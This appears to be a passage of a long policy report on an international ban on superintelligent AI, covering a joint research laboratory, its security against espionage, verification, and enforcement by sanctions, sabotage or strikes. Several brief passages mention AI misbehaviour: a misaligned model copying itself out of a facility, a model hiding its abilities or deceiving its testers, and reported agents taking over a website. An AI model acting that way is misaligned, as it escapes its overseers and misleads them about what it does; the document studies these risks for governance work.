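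Some conditions are worse now. Private companies develop AI, many more people know how to build it, and nobody has seen it destroy a city. Uranium turned out to be more common than the consultants had thought, which would have undermined their planned monopoly. Better algorithms could similarly undermine a monopoly on chips.

The balance between the two main powers is better than it was in 1946, though. The United States has far more chips than China, but its lead in models may be only a few months. Neither side can expect a long monopoly, and both have AI work for inspectors to examine and secrets they would want to keep.

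A joint laboratory would still bring back Wallace's problem. Washington would give away its lead if American companies had to hand over their weights and training methods to a site with Chinese staff on the first day. If China had to declare all its chips before the laboratory opened, Beijing would see a repeat of Baruch's survey. The founders could avoid part of this problem by starting with models whose weights are already public. Neither side would then have to give up a secret first, and the early experiments would be on weaker and safer systems. Later stages would need both governments to hand over secrets at the same time.

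### The objection that nobody knows how to do it

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a joint laboratory even if every government supports it. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare it to an international collaboration of alchemists, who still couldn't turn lead into gold by working together. Moving AI research into one laboratory changes who does it and how fast, but doesn't give the researchers a way to align an ASI.

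Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about who would run the laboratory. They argue that an official whose job is to approve research will tend to approve it, and that this one would have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades while clever people promised a cure for cancer. They give two examples from 1986. Operators at Chernobyl went ahead with the test that destroyed the reactor after earlier attempts had failed in 1982, 1984 and 1985. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession, and its crew of seven died. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people seem able to tolerate only about three delays.

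Two disasters are not enough to establish a limit of three, and NASA had postponed the previous shuttle flight more than three times before launching it safely. But pressure of this kind is common, and even good managers would make mistakes if they faced it for long enough. Suppose they correctly refuse a fatal proposal 99% of the time, and receive 100 such proposals over the life of the laboratory. The chance that they refuse them all is 37% (0.99^100). If a second board also had to approve each proposal, and it was equally careful and independent of the first, the chance would rise to 99%. But both boards would probably read the same reports by the same scientists, and would often make the same mistakes.

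MAGIC would have to stop if it could not prove its models safe, but its own leaders would apply that rule. The IOCCR's members could stop it without its leaders' agreement, which is a better safeguard against an official who can't say no. Neither safeguard would help if the tests were misleading and everyone believed the next model was safe.

The comparison with alchemy also partly supports the case for the laboratory. Chemistry eventually grew out of alchemy, partly because a failed experiment rarely killed anyone except the alchemist. AI researchers could learn in the same way from models too weak to do much harm. The two sides disagree about whether those lessons would still hold for a system far more capable than its makers. Hausenloy and colleagues think researchers could reach such a system safely by taking small steps from a safe design. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a method could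 pass every test on weaker models and then fail on the first system powerful enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day. They would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent, so that whoever attempted it had a better chance of understanding the problem. That could take decades, and the ban would have to hold until then.

### Winning the race, or causing the accident

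If the laboratory built an ASI that obeyed its operators, they would have won the race. Ball's objection is strongest in this case, because no later competitor could check them. The IOCCR design would forbid the organisation from using advanced AI except for a few purposes, such as developing safer AI and defences. This rule is easy to enforce while the laboratory's best model is a chatbot, but may be impossible to enforce once it has an ASI.

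A member state might also try to take over the laboratory. Singapore could not defend a site against a great power, while a site in the United States or China would be easy for the host government to seize. The Acheson–Lilienthal report addressed this risk by proposing to spread nuclear facilities evenly among countries. But if AI facilities were spread this way and the treaty collapsed, each host would be left with some of the world's best chips, researchers and models, and the race would restart from a more dangerous point than where it had stopped.

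The laboratory could also cause the disaster it was set up to prevent. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how long the ban would have to last without the laboratory. As an example with invented numbers, suppose hidden projects carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, permitted research alone would take 50 years to solve alignment, and the laboratory would cut this to 20.

| Course | Laboratory's own risk of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
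|---|---|---|
| Ban for 50 years, no laboratory | None | 78% |
| Ban for 20 years, with a laboratory | 5% | 86% |
| Ban for 20 years, with a laboratory | 14% | 78% |
| Ban for 20 years, with a laboratory | 25% | 68% |

On these figures, the laboratory is worth having if its own risk over the 20 years is below about 14%. Better enforcement would lower that limit. If hidden projects carried a risk of only 0.1% a year, the limit would be about 3%. A government therefore has more reason to open a laboratory if it doubts its inspectors or expects the ban to fail soon.

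Nobody can estimate the laboratory's own risk well today, but it would be small while the staff worked only on models already in use, and would rise as they moved to more capable ones. The members could therefore limit the laboratory to existing models at first and require a separate vote for every increase in capability. Before each vote, people who do not work at the laboratory would have to estimate the added risk as a number. Even a rough estimate would then be on record before the experiment began.

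## Keeping the laboratory's work secret

A joint laboratory would hold models and training methods that nobody else could legally develop, so covert projects would try to steal them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which people act out a race to build AI. Stealing model weights or methods was one of the most common moves, and players often discovered the theft only near the end of the game, when it threatened to undo all their earlier successes.

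The laboratory would have to guard its safety research too, because some of it would also make AI more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training models on people's judgements. A rival that had stolen this method before researchers published it could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards.

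Methods are much harder to guard than models. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the laboratory's only link to the outside carried 100 kilobits a second, a thief would need about five years to copy the model over it. Ten pages explaining how to train the model would take under three seconds, and a scientist could remember the main idea without copying anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, and the experts they consulted worried most about leaks through people, whether by bribery, blackmail, planted employees or careless talk.

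A thief can use a stolen model immediately but needs chips and engineers to apply a stolen method. Once applied, the method can improve one model after another. Covert projects would be short of chips, so they would gain most from methods that save computation.

### How much to hide

The founders could keep only the results confidential, publishing nothing until reviewers had cleared it. This takes little effort and stops people from learning dangerous methods by reading papers, but it doesn't stop hackers or spies from stealing them.

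A closed site protects the weights well and the methods to some extent, but it makes research slower and more expensive, and some of the best researchers would refuse to work there.

Hiding the laboratory's existence would protect it from attackers who didn't know where to look. But rivals might notice its electricity use, or that a thousand well-known researchers had left their jobs. In the earlier example, a project known to 1,000 people had only a 14% chance of staying secret for a year.

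### The consortium's security measures

Hausenloy and colleagues want their laboratory to be among the most secure places on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks and would use specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would control who came in. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so that few people saw the whole project.

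The staff would also go through strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues compare these with the checks on scientists at nuclear facilities, which cover their finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Everyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement, and those who broke it could go to prison. Former staff could not join similar AI projects.

The threat of prison would work best against someone who leaked for money and stayed within reach of the courts. A scientist who spied for a member government could fly home, and many countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens. The treaty would have to require members to prosecute their own citizens for spying, but a government that had ordered the theft would be unlikely to comply.

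### Security Level 5

The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for AI developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions of the attackers:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
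| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The joint laboratory would need security level 5, since stealing its work would be a top priority for any state with a covert project. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of what this would require. Developers would keep the weights of their most dangerous models in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, where computers run only approved code. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would stop anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if every other defence failed. Nobody would be allowed to be alone in the most sensitive areas, and shielding would block the radio signals that computers give off.

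Larger transfers between enclaves would have to be carried on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. That would limit Hausenloy and colleagues' alternative plan for a network of up to ten laboratories. The draft also treats a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but does not yet include measures designed specifically for it, which a laboratory created to study dangerous AI would need before it could open.

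Protecting methods at level 5 would change researchers' lives more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list includes on-site housing, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Current developers are far from this level of security. Belfield wrote in 2025 that no company met even level 3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), security assessments now put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. An attacker at level 5 has a thousand times the budget of one at level 3.

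Some recent failures needed much less than that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

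Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Building such facilities would take years and tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before then.

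Unlike a company, the joint laboratory would have no customers, so its models would not need an internet connection, and governments could vet its staff more thoroughly than an employer can. Even so, if it opened in the next year or two, its security would probably be below level 5. This is another reason to start with models whose weights are already public, since nobody needs to steal those.

### The Manhattan Project's secrets

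Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as an example of a well-kept secret. The project hid its purpose from most of its 130,000 workers, American newspapers agreed not to write about atomic research, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Some news still got out. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaks, and in 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a "forbidden city" in New Mexico. This was Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb.

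The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. At least three other people there spied for the Soviets: the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. George Koval spied at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

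The authorities took a long time to find the spies. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, Koval in 2007 and Seborer in 2019. A joint laboratory might also believe for decades that nobody had stolen its work.

Los Alamos had four known spies among a few thousand staff, or roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of employing at least one spy (1 − 0.999^1000), and one with 100 people would have about a 10% chance. Dividing the work would limit what each spy could learn. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to strictly limit what staff knew about work outside their own, but Robert Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory. The meeting helped them solve those problems, but it also revealed more of the work to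 any spies who attended.

A joint laboratory might have to keep its secrets for decades in peacetime, whereas the Manhattan Project had to keep its main secret for about three years, during a war in which most of its scientists feared a German bomb. The laboratory's staff could also steal documents much more easily than the Manhattan Project's could. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI computers to a personal account while setting up AI businesses in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. A jury has since convicted Ding of economic espionage.

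### Would a multinational staff leak more?

Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, came to Los Alamos with a British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet its own scientists. But an all-American staff would have leaked too, because Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were American citizens.

A joint laboratory would find it harder to keep secrets than the wartime allies did. The United States and China would probably be the states most able to use its methods in a covert project, and they would also supply many of its staff. Either government could send a spy and vouch for that person's loyalty. Even honest scientists would eventually go home knowing how to build the forbidden systems, and their governments could put them to work if the treaty collapsed.

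Hausenloy and colleagues propose limiting which countries take part in the most sensitive research. This would reduce the number of possible spies, but it would also leave some members with no independent way to know what the laboratory was doing, and they might respond by spying on it.

If the United States and China received the same results at the same time, they would have less reason to steal from the laboratory, though each could still use the results in secret at home. Equal access therefore works best for safety findings and finished products. The methods for making AI more capable would have to stay inside the laboratory, and member countries would need some other way to check how the laboratory used them.

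### Checking the laboratory without spreading its secrets

Members would want to know that the laboratory was staying within its agreed limits and that no government was controlling it. But inspectors who could check all of the laboratory's work could also copy it. In January 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence agents had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

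Nuclear experts have tried to build equipment that reveals only the answer to an agreed question. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure plutonium from a warhead and show only a green or red light, without revealing the warhead's design. They never put the system into use. Similar software at the laboratory could read the computer logs and report only whether every training run was approved and stayed below its permitted size. Experts from rival countries would have to examine the software and the computer it ran on, because either could be rigged.

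Members could not learn from a green light whether the next experiment was safe. To judge that, reviewers would have to read the methods, question the staff and test the models. This needn't add much to the risk of a leak. Adding 20 outside reviewers to a staff of 1,000 would raise the chance of at least one spy from 63% to 64%, if reviewers were as likely as staff to be spies. The 20 reviewers would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of noticing a fatal flaw that the staff had missed, if each independently had a 10% chance of noticing it. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

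The reviewers would see more compartments of the laboratory's work than most employees, so a spy among them could do more damage. To reduce that risk, the reviewers could do their most sensitive work at the site, on its computers, and leave with only an agreed written judgement.

### The danger of a hidden laboratory

If the laboratory's existence were secret, other states could not check it, and a rival that found it would probably take it for a covert project. The rival might then restart its own research or attack the site, as Israel attacked a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. Declaring the laboratory would not guarantee its safety, since Israel also bombed a reactor in 1981 that Iraq had declared to the IAEA, but it would give other states a way to settle their doubts before acting.

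The founders would also have to corrupt their own inspections by arranging for inspectors to overlook the laboratory's chips. A project that was secretly breaking the ban could then claim to be part of the laboratory, and most inspectors would not know whether to believe it. The founders could avoid these problems by announcing that the laboratory exists, and they could still hide the layout of its site and the names of some staff.

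### Secrecy and safety research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness about AI capabilities could make a race closer, leaving the leading developer less time to work on safety. He thought openness about safety methods was more likely to help. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that developers need some openness to earn each other's trust, but should not share everything.

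Under a monopoly, publishing a method could no longer help a legal competitor, but it could help a covert project. Openness about safety would matter more than it does now, because no other laboratory could repeat the experiments and find the mistakes.

Outside critics do find problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Developers also have reasons to keep accidents secret. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet about an incident in which the company's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board.

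Dividing the work can also hide dangers from the staff. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them enough about the material to recognise the danger, and Feynman had to persuade the army to let him explain it to them. In an AI laboratory, one team might know that a model could hide its abilities and another that the model was about to get more computing power, without anyone knowing both.

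Secrecy also makes people repeat work. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption in 1973. Three researchers in the United States, unaware of his work, invented it again in 1977, and it became one of the main ways to protect data on the internet. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. Alignment researchers outside the joint laboratory could similarly spend years on a problem its staff had already solved, or on an approach they knew would fail.

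Employees who noticed a danger might be afraid to report it, because leakers could go to prison under the non-disclosure agreements that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. The treaty would need to protect anyone who took a concern to the enforcement body, even if doing so revealed another compartment's secrets. Governments would find it harder to agree to protect people who went to the press, though a whistleblower might have no alternative if the member governments were involved in the problem.

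### Publishing after review

The laboratory could avoid some of these problems by publishing its safety results after reviewers had removed anything dangerous. AI companies already do something similar. METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model that included five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states whether the redactions hid anything important to its conclusions. Reviewers at the joint laboratory could make a similar public statement, so that readers would not have to rely entirely on its managers' word.

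Scientists outside the laboratory could not repeat an experiment if the paper left out the method, or test a claim about a model they couldn't use. Reviewers deciding what to publish would also struggle, like the officials enforcing the research ban, to tell safety methods from dangerous ones. Nobody could take a method back after publication, so cautious reviewers would keep many useful results secret.

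Managers might also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing failures. The laboratory could reduce this risk by having outside reviewers decide what to withhold and reconsider each decision every year. It could also announce that an experiment had failed, even when the details had to stay secret. Governments deciding whether to continue would need to know, for example, if a model had deceived its testers.

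## Stopping a state or group that breaks the ban

If inspectors find a forbidden AI project in a member state, the police there can usually raid it and arrest the people involved. It is much harder to stop a government that runs or protects such a project, or a country that never joined the agreement.

### The steps in Article XII

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a member may act against any state or group if there is "credible evidence" that it is trying to build ASI or is about to start. Scher and colleagues list the milder measures first:

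- Trade restrictions or economic sanctions.
- Restrictions on the target's assets.
- Visa bans.
- An appeal to the UN Security Council.

If these fail, the member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and requires them to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must avoid harming civilians "wherever practical", and must not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change the government. It must publicly name its targets and state what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition confirms that the work has ended, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

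In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over an attack that meets these conditions. A government whose data centre had just been bombed could easily get out of this promise by saying that the attack was disproportionate. The rule that sanctions must be tried before an attack is also weak, because it does not apply in emergencies and the attacker decides what counts as one.

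Under the draft, a member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that the accuser will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

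The text hardly changed between the book's version and the November 2025 report, but the supervision of attacks did. The earlier *Article XII* required the Executive Council to review every attack and report to the Conference of the Parties. The later version keeps the review but drops the requirement to report. According to MIRI's summary, the Council would start with only the United States and China and would decide unanimously. Either could therefore block a finding that its own attack was unjustified, or a challenge inspection on its own soil. If one of them bombed a smaller country by mistake, that country would have to appeal to a body on which the attacker had a veto.

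### Would the milder steps work?

Sanctions have a mixed record against weapons programmes. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 after years of pressure, and the Security Council lifted most of its sanctions in return. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building nuclear weapons.

Seizing shipments sometimes helps. In October 2003 the United States and its allies diverted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme, though it had already been negotiating for months.

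An AI project should be more vulnerable to sanctions than a nuclear one, because few factories make its chips and the chips wear out. But sanctions are slow, so they work better against a state that still has to buy most of its chips and do little against one that already has them.

A member that expelled its inspectors would have plenty of computing power. A data centre with a million H100s, running at half speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 56 hours. Building ASI would take much more than one such training run, but the other members might have only months to react before the defector had a dangerous system. This period is called the breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on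 quick detection and on governments' willingness to act.

### Yudkowsky's argument for air strikes

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME in March 2023. He had declined to sign a recent open letter asking AI companies to pause the largest training runs for six months, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to stop such runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

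He reasoned that if a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, including people in countries that had stayed out of the project, then a war between nations would be less bad than letting the project finish. He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear war, and Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The headline misstated what he wanted the allies to do, though he would accept some risk of nuclear war.

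He gave two further reasons for being so blunt. People who propose a law or treaty should admit that it relies on force, so that others can judge whether it is worth using force for. And countries should announce in advance what they would fight over, since he thinks both world wars began partly because countries had not made this clear.

A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects in a comment that the proposal goes well beyond an enforceable treaty, because it would mean attacking countries that never signed. Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal is extraordinary. He doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

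### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think that states will sabotage one another's attempts to build ASI whether or not anyone signs a treaty, and that open threats would make the sabotage less dangerous. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

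The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack brings a nuclear reply, but under MAIM the attack comes before the rival succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It also argues that a bid for dominance through ASI could count as an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defence.

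MAIM would let AI development continue up to a danger point, such as thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. The MIRI draft sets its limit much earlier and defines it by things inspectors can count. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a rival could approach MAIM's limit in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, and might then cross it too quickly for anyone to respond. MAIM is also circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out their threats, but would need the threats to obtain the inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise doubts that rivals can see each other's progress well enough.

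Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give a rival months or years to respond, and that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

Events since then fit the critics' account better. AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, yet no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a leading company's training runs in response.

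Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discovered that a training run had been corrupted could go back to an earlier saved copy. In war games about AI, the United States and China have often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

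Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they point out that the victim of sabotage loses the same AI programme it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. If that is all it stands to lose, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That would slow the rival, but it would also make its project harder to destroy.

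*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions the premise that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are only months apart. Delaney's later *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI by at least six months.

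Six months is far shorter than the decades MIRI wants. MAIM would also make some other tasks harder. Delaney points out that governments that wanted MAIM to work might avoid security level 5 so that rivals could see into their projects, but a joint laboratory would need that level of security.

### A wartime alliance as the model

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence cannot be enough, because some companies and governments will believe they can win the race and survive. Somebody has to make it impossible for them to succeed. The paper therefore compares the ban to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Hitler. Even the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The comparison is also meant to show how much countries will spend when they feel threatened, since the Second World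 War took more than 40% of American output at its peak.

Those alliances formed against armies that were already attacking. The United States and China would have to unite against a system that nobody has built and that either of them might build. The Chinese example is also not very reassuring, because Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, more than four years before Japan surrendered. MIRI admits that the danger from ASI is less clear and less external than an invading army, but expects the danger to become clearer.

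### Would a strike be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

Article XII relies on the second exception and says that self-defence against ASI may require striking first. Some lawyers think the Charter never allows a first strike. Many others accept one when an attack is about to happen, citing an American protest after British forces destroyed the steamship *Caroline* in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the United States claimed a wider right to act before a threat had fully formed, but few governments have accepted it.

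A data centre a year away from ASI would not meet Webster's test. A government might argue that this was its last chance to act, which Britain listed in 2017 as one factor in deciding whether an attack is imminent. But there still has to be an attack, and a country that builds ASI to cure diseases and loses control of it has been reckless without attacking anyone.

The MIRI draft can't remove this difficulty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it. Members can promise each other not to object to a strike, but a non-member they bomb keeps its right of self-defence. The UN Charter also overrides other treaties where they conflict. A member might consent in advance to force on its own territory, though lawyers disagree about whether it could later withdraw that consent.

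The Security Council offers a sounder route, because its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on ASI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. If the United States and China supported the ban, they would still have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto it. Any of the five could later veto action against itself or an ally, which is why Baruch wanted in 1946 to abolish the veto for atomic violations.

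MAIM is even harder to justify legally, since the Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it. The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Most experts would count a cyberattack that destroyed equipment as force, but they might disagree about one that only deleted a model's weights.

### Osirak and its effects

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor near Baghdad that France was building for Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

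Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent in the notes to his TIME article. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi programme in detail, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Before the strike, Iraq had no organised effort to build a bomb, and the reactor was poorly suited to making one, partly because French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons programme, which enriched uranium instead of using a reactor and eventually employed thousands of people. The IAEA discovered its full size only after the 1991 Gulf War.

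The strike clearly didn't end Iraq's interest in the bomb, and the Iraqis learned from it to hide their nuclear work, though it's impossible to know what they would have done with a working reactor. Israel's 2007 attack on Syria's secret reactor turned out better, since nobody has found evidence that Syria built another. Syria had depended on North Korean help, whereas Iraq found a method that its own scientists could pursue.

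### The strikes on Iran

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American bombers joined the attack nine days later, dropping very heavy bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years.

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the first campaign.

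Like the missing uranium, model weights and training methods could survive a strike, and they are even harder to eliminate because the owner can keep copies in several places. Chips are more like Syria's reactor, because a country without advanced chip factories could not replace them if the export controls held. A hidden cluster of 6,400 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year. If a strike destroyed 80% of the chips, the remaining 1,280 would need five years. A strike is therefore most useful against a state that cannot make or smuggle in more chips, and least useful against China or the United States.

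### Attacks on data centres

Iran has shown that data centres are easy to damage. The day after the opening American and Israeli strikes in 2026, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports structural damage, power failures and flooding from firefighting. Amazon had designed the sites' security to keep out intruders, not drones. In September the sites were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

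Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres is the best evidence so far of what such a strike would do, though Iran was not trying to stop AI research. A few cheap drones put very expensive buildings out of use for more than six months. Amazon stayed in business because it told its customers to move their work to other regions. A state or group that broke the ban could also move its work if it had several sites, unless the attackers found them all.

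Civilians also suffered. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reports disruption to banking, two days without trading on the UAE's stock market and tens of thousands of stranded air travellers. The war itself must have caused much of this, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model may also store a hospital's records. Article XII directs members to limit such harm, and following the draft's advice to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers would help.

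Iran hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, although neither country had launched the attack on Iran. Members of an AI agreement should expect similar retaliation against their declared sites, whose locations would be in a register. Data centre owners in the Gulf are already discussing building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, but a cluster of a few thousand chips would be small and cool enough.

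### A defector with nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no one has ever bombed a nuclear power to stop it from developing a new technology. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test in 1964. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked the sites. Neither country attacked, even though China had no nuclear weapons the first time and only a few the second.

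In 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. None of these conventional attacks on nuclear powers led to a nuclear response, so a limited strike on a data centre might not either. But Delaney warns that AI data centres are so important to economic and military power that the victim could see a strike on them as the start of a larger attack.

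Yudkowsky imagines that Britain, the United States and China all believe a Russian cluster might kill everyone. In his scenario, they would attack it even if Russia was certain to reply with nuclear weapons. He argues that the worst outcome would be for Russia to build the cluster thinking they were bluffing. A clear warning would lower that risk, but Russia would find it hard to believe, because both sides would know that Russia might retaliate against the allies' cities.

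Cutting off the supply of advanced chips would be a safer way to stop Russia or North Korea, which have few of them. That would not work against the United States or China, which already have plenty. If one of them left the agreement, the other could threaten sabotage or a return to the race, but could not disarm it by force without risking nuclear war. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

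### When would a strike be worth the risk?

A government could try to work out the answer. A strike looks worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the suspected project is real, *q* is the chance that the strike would stop it, *L* is the number of deaths to expect if a real project continues, and *C* is the number of deaths to expect from the strike and what follows. It therefore pays to strike when *p* is greater than *C* / (*q* × *L*).

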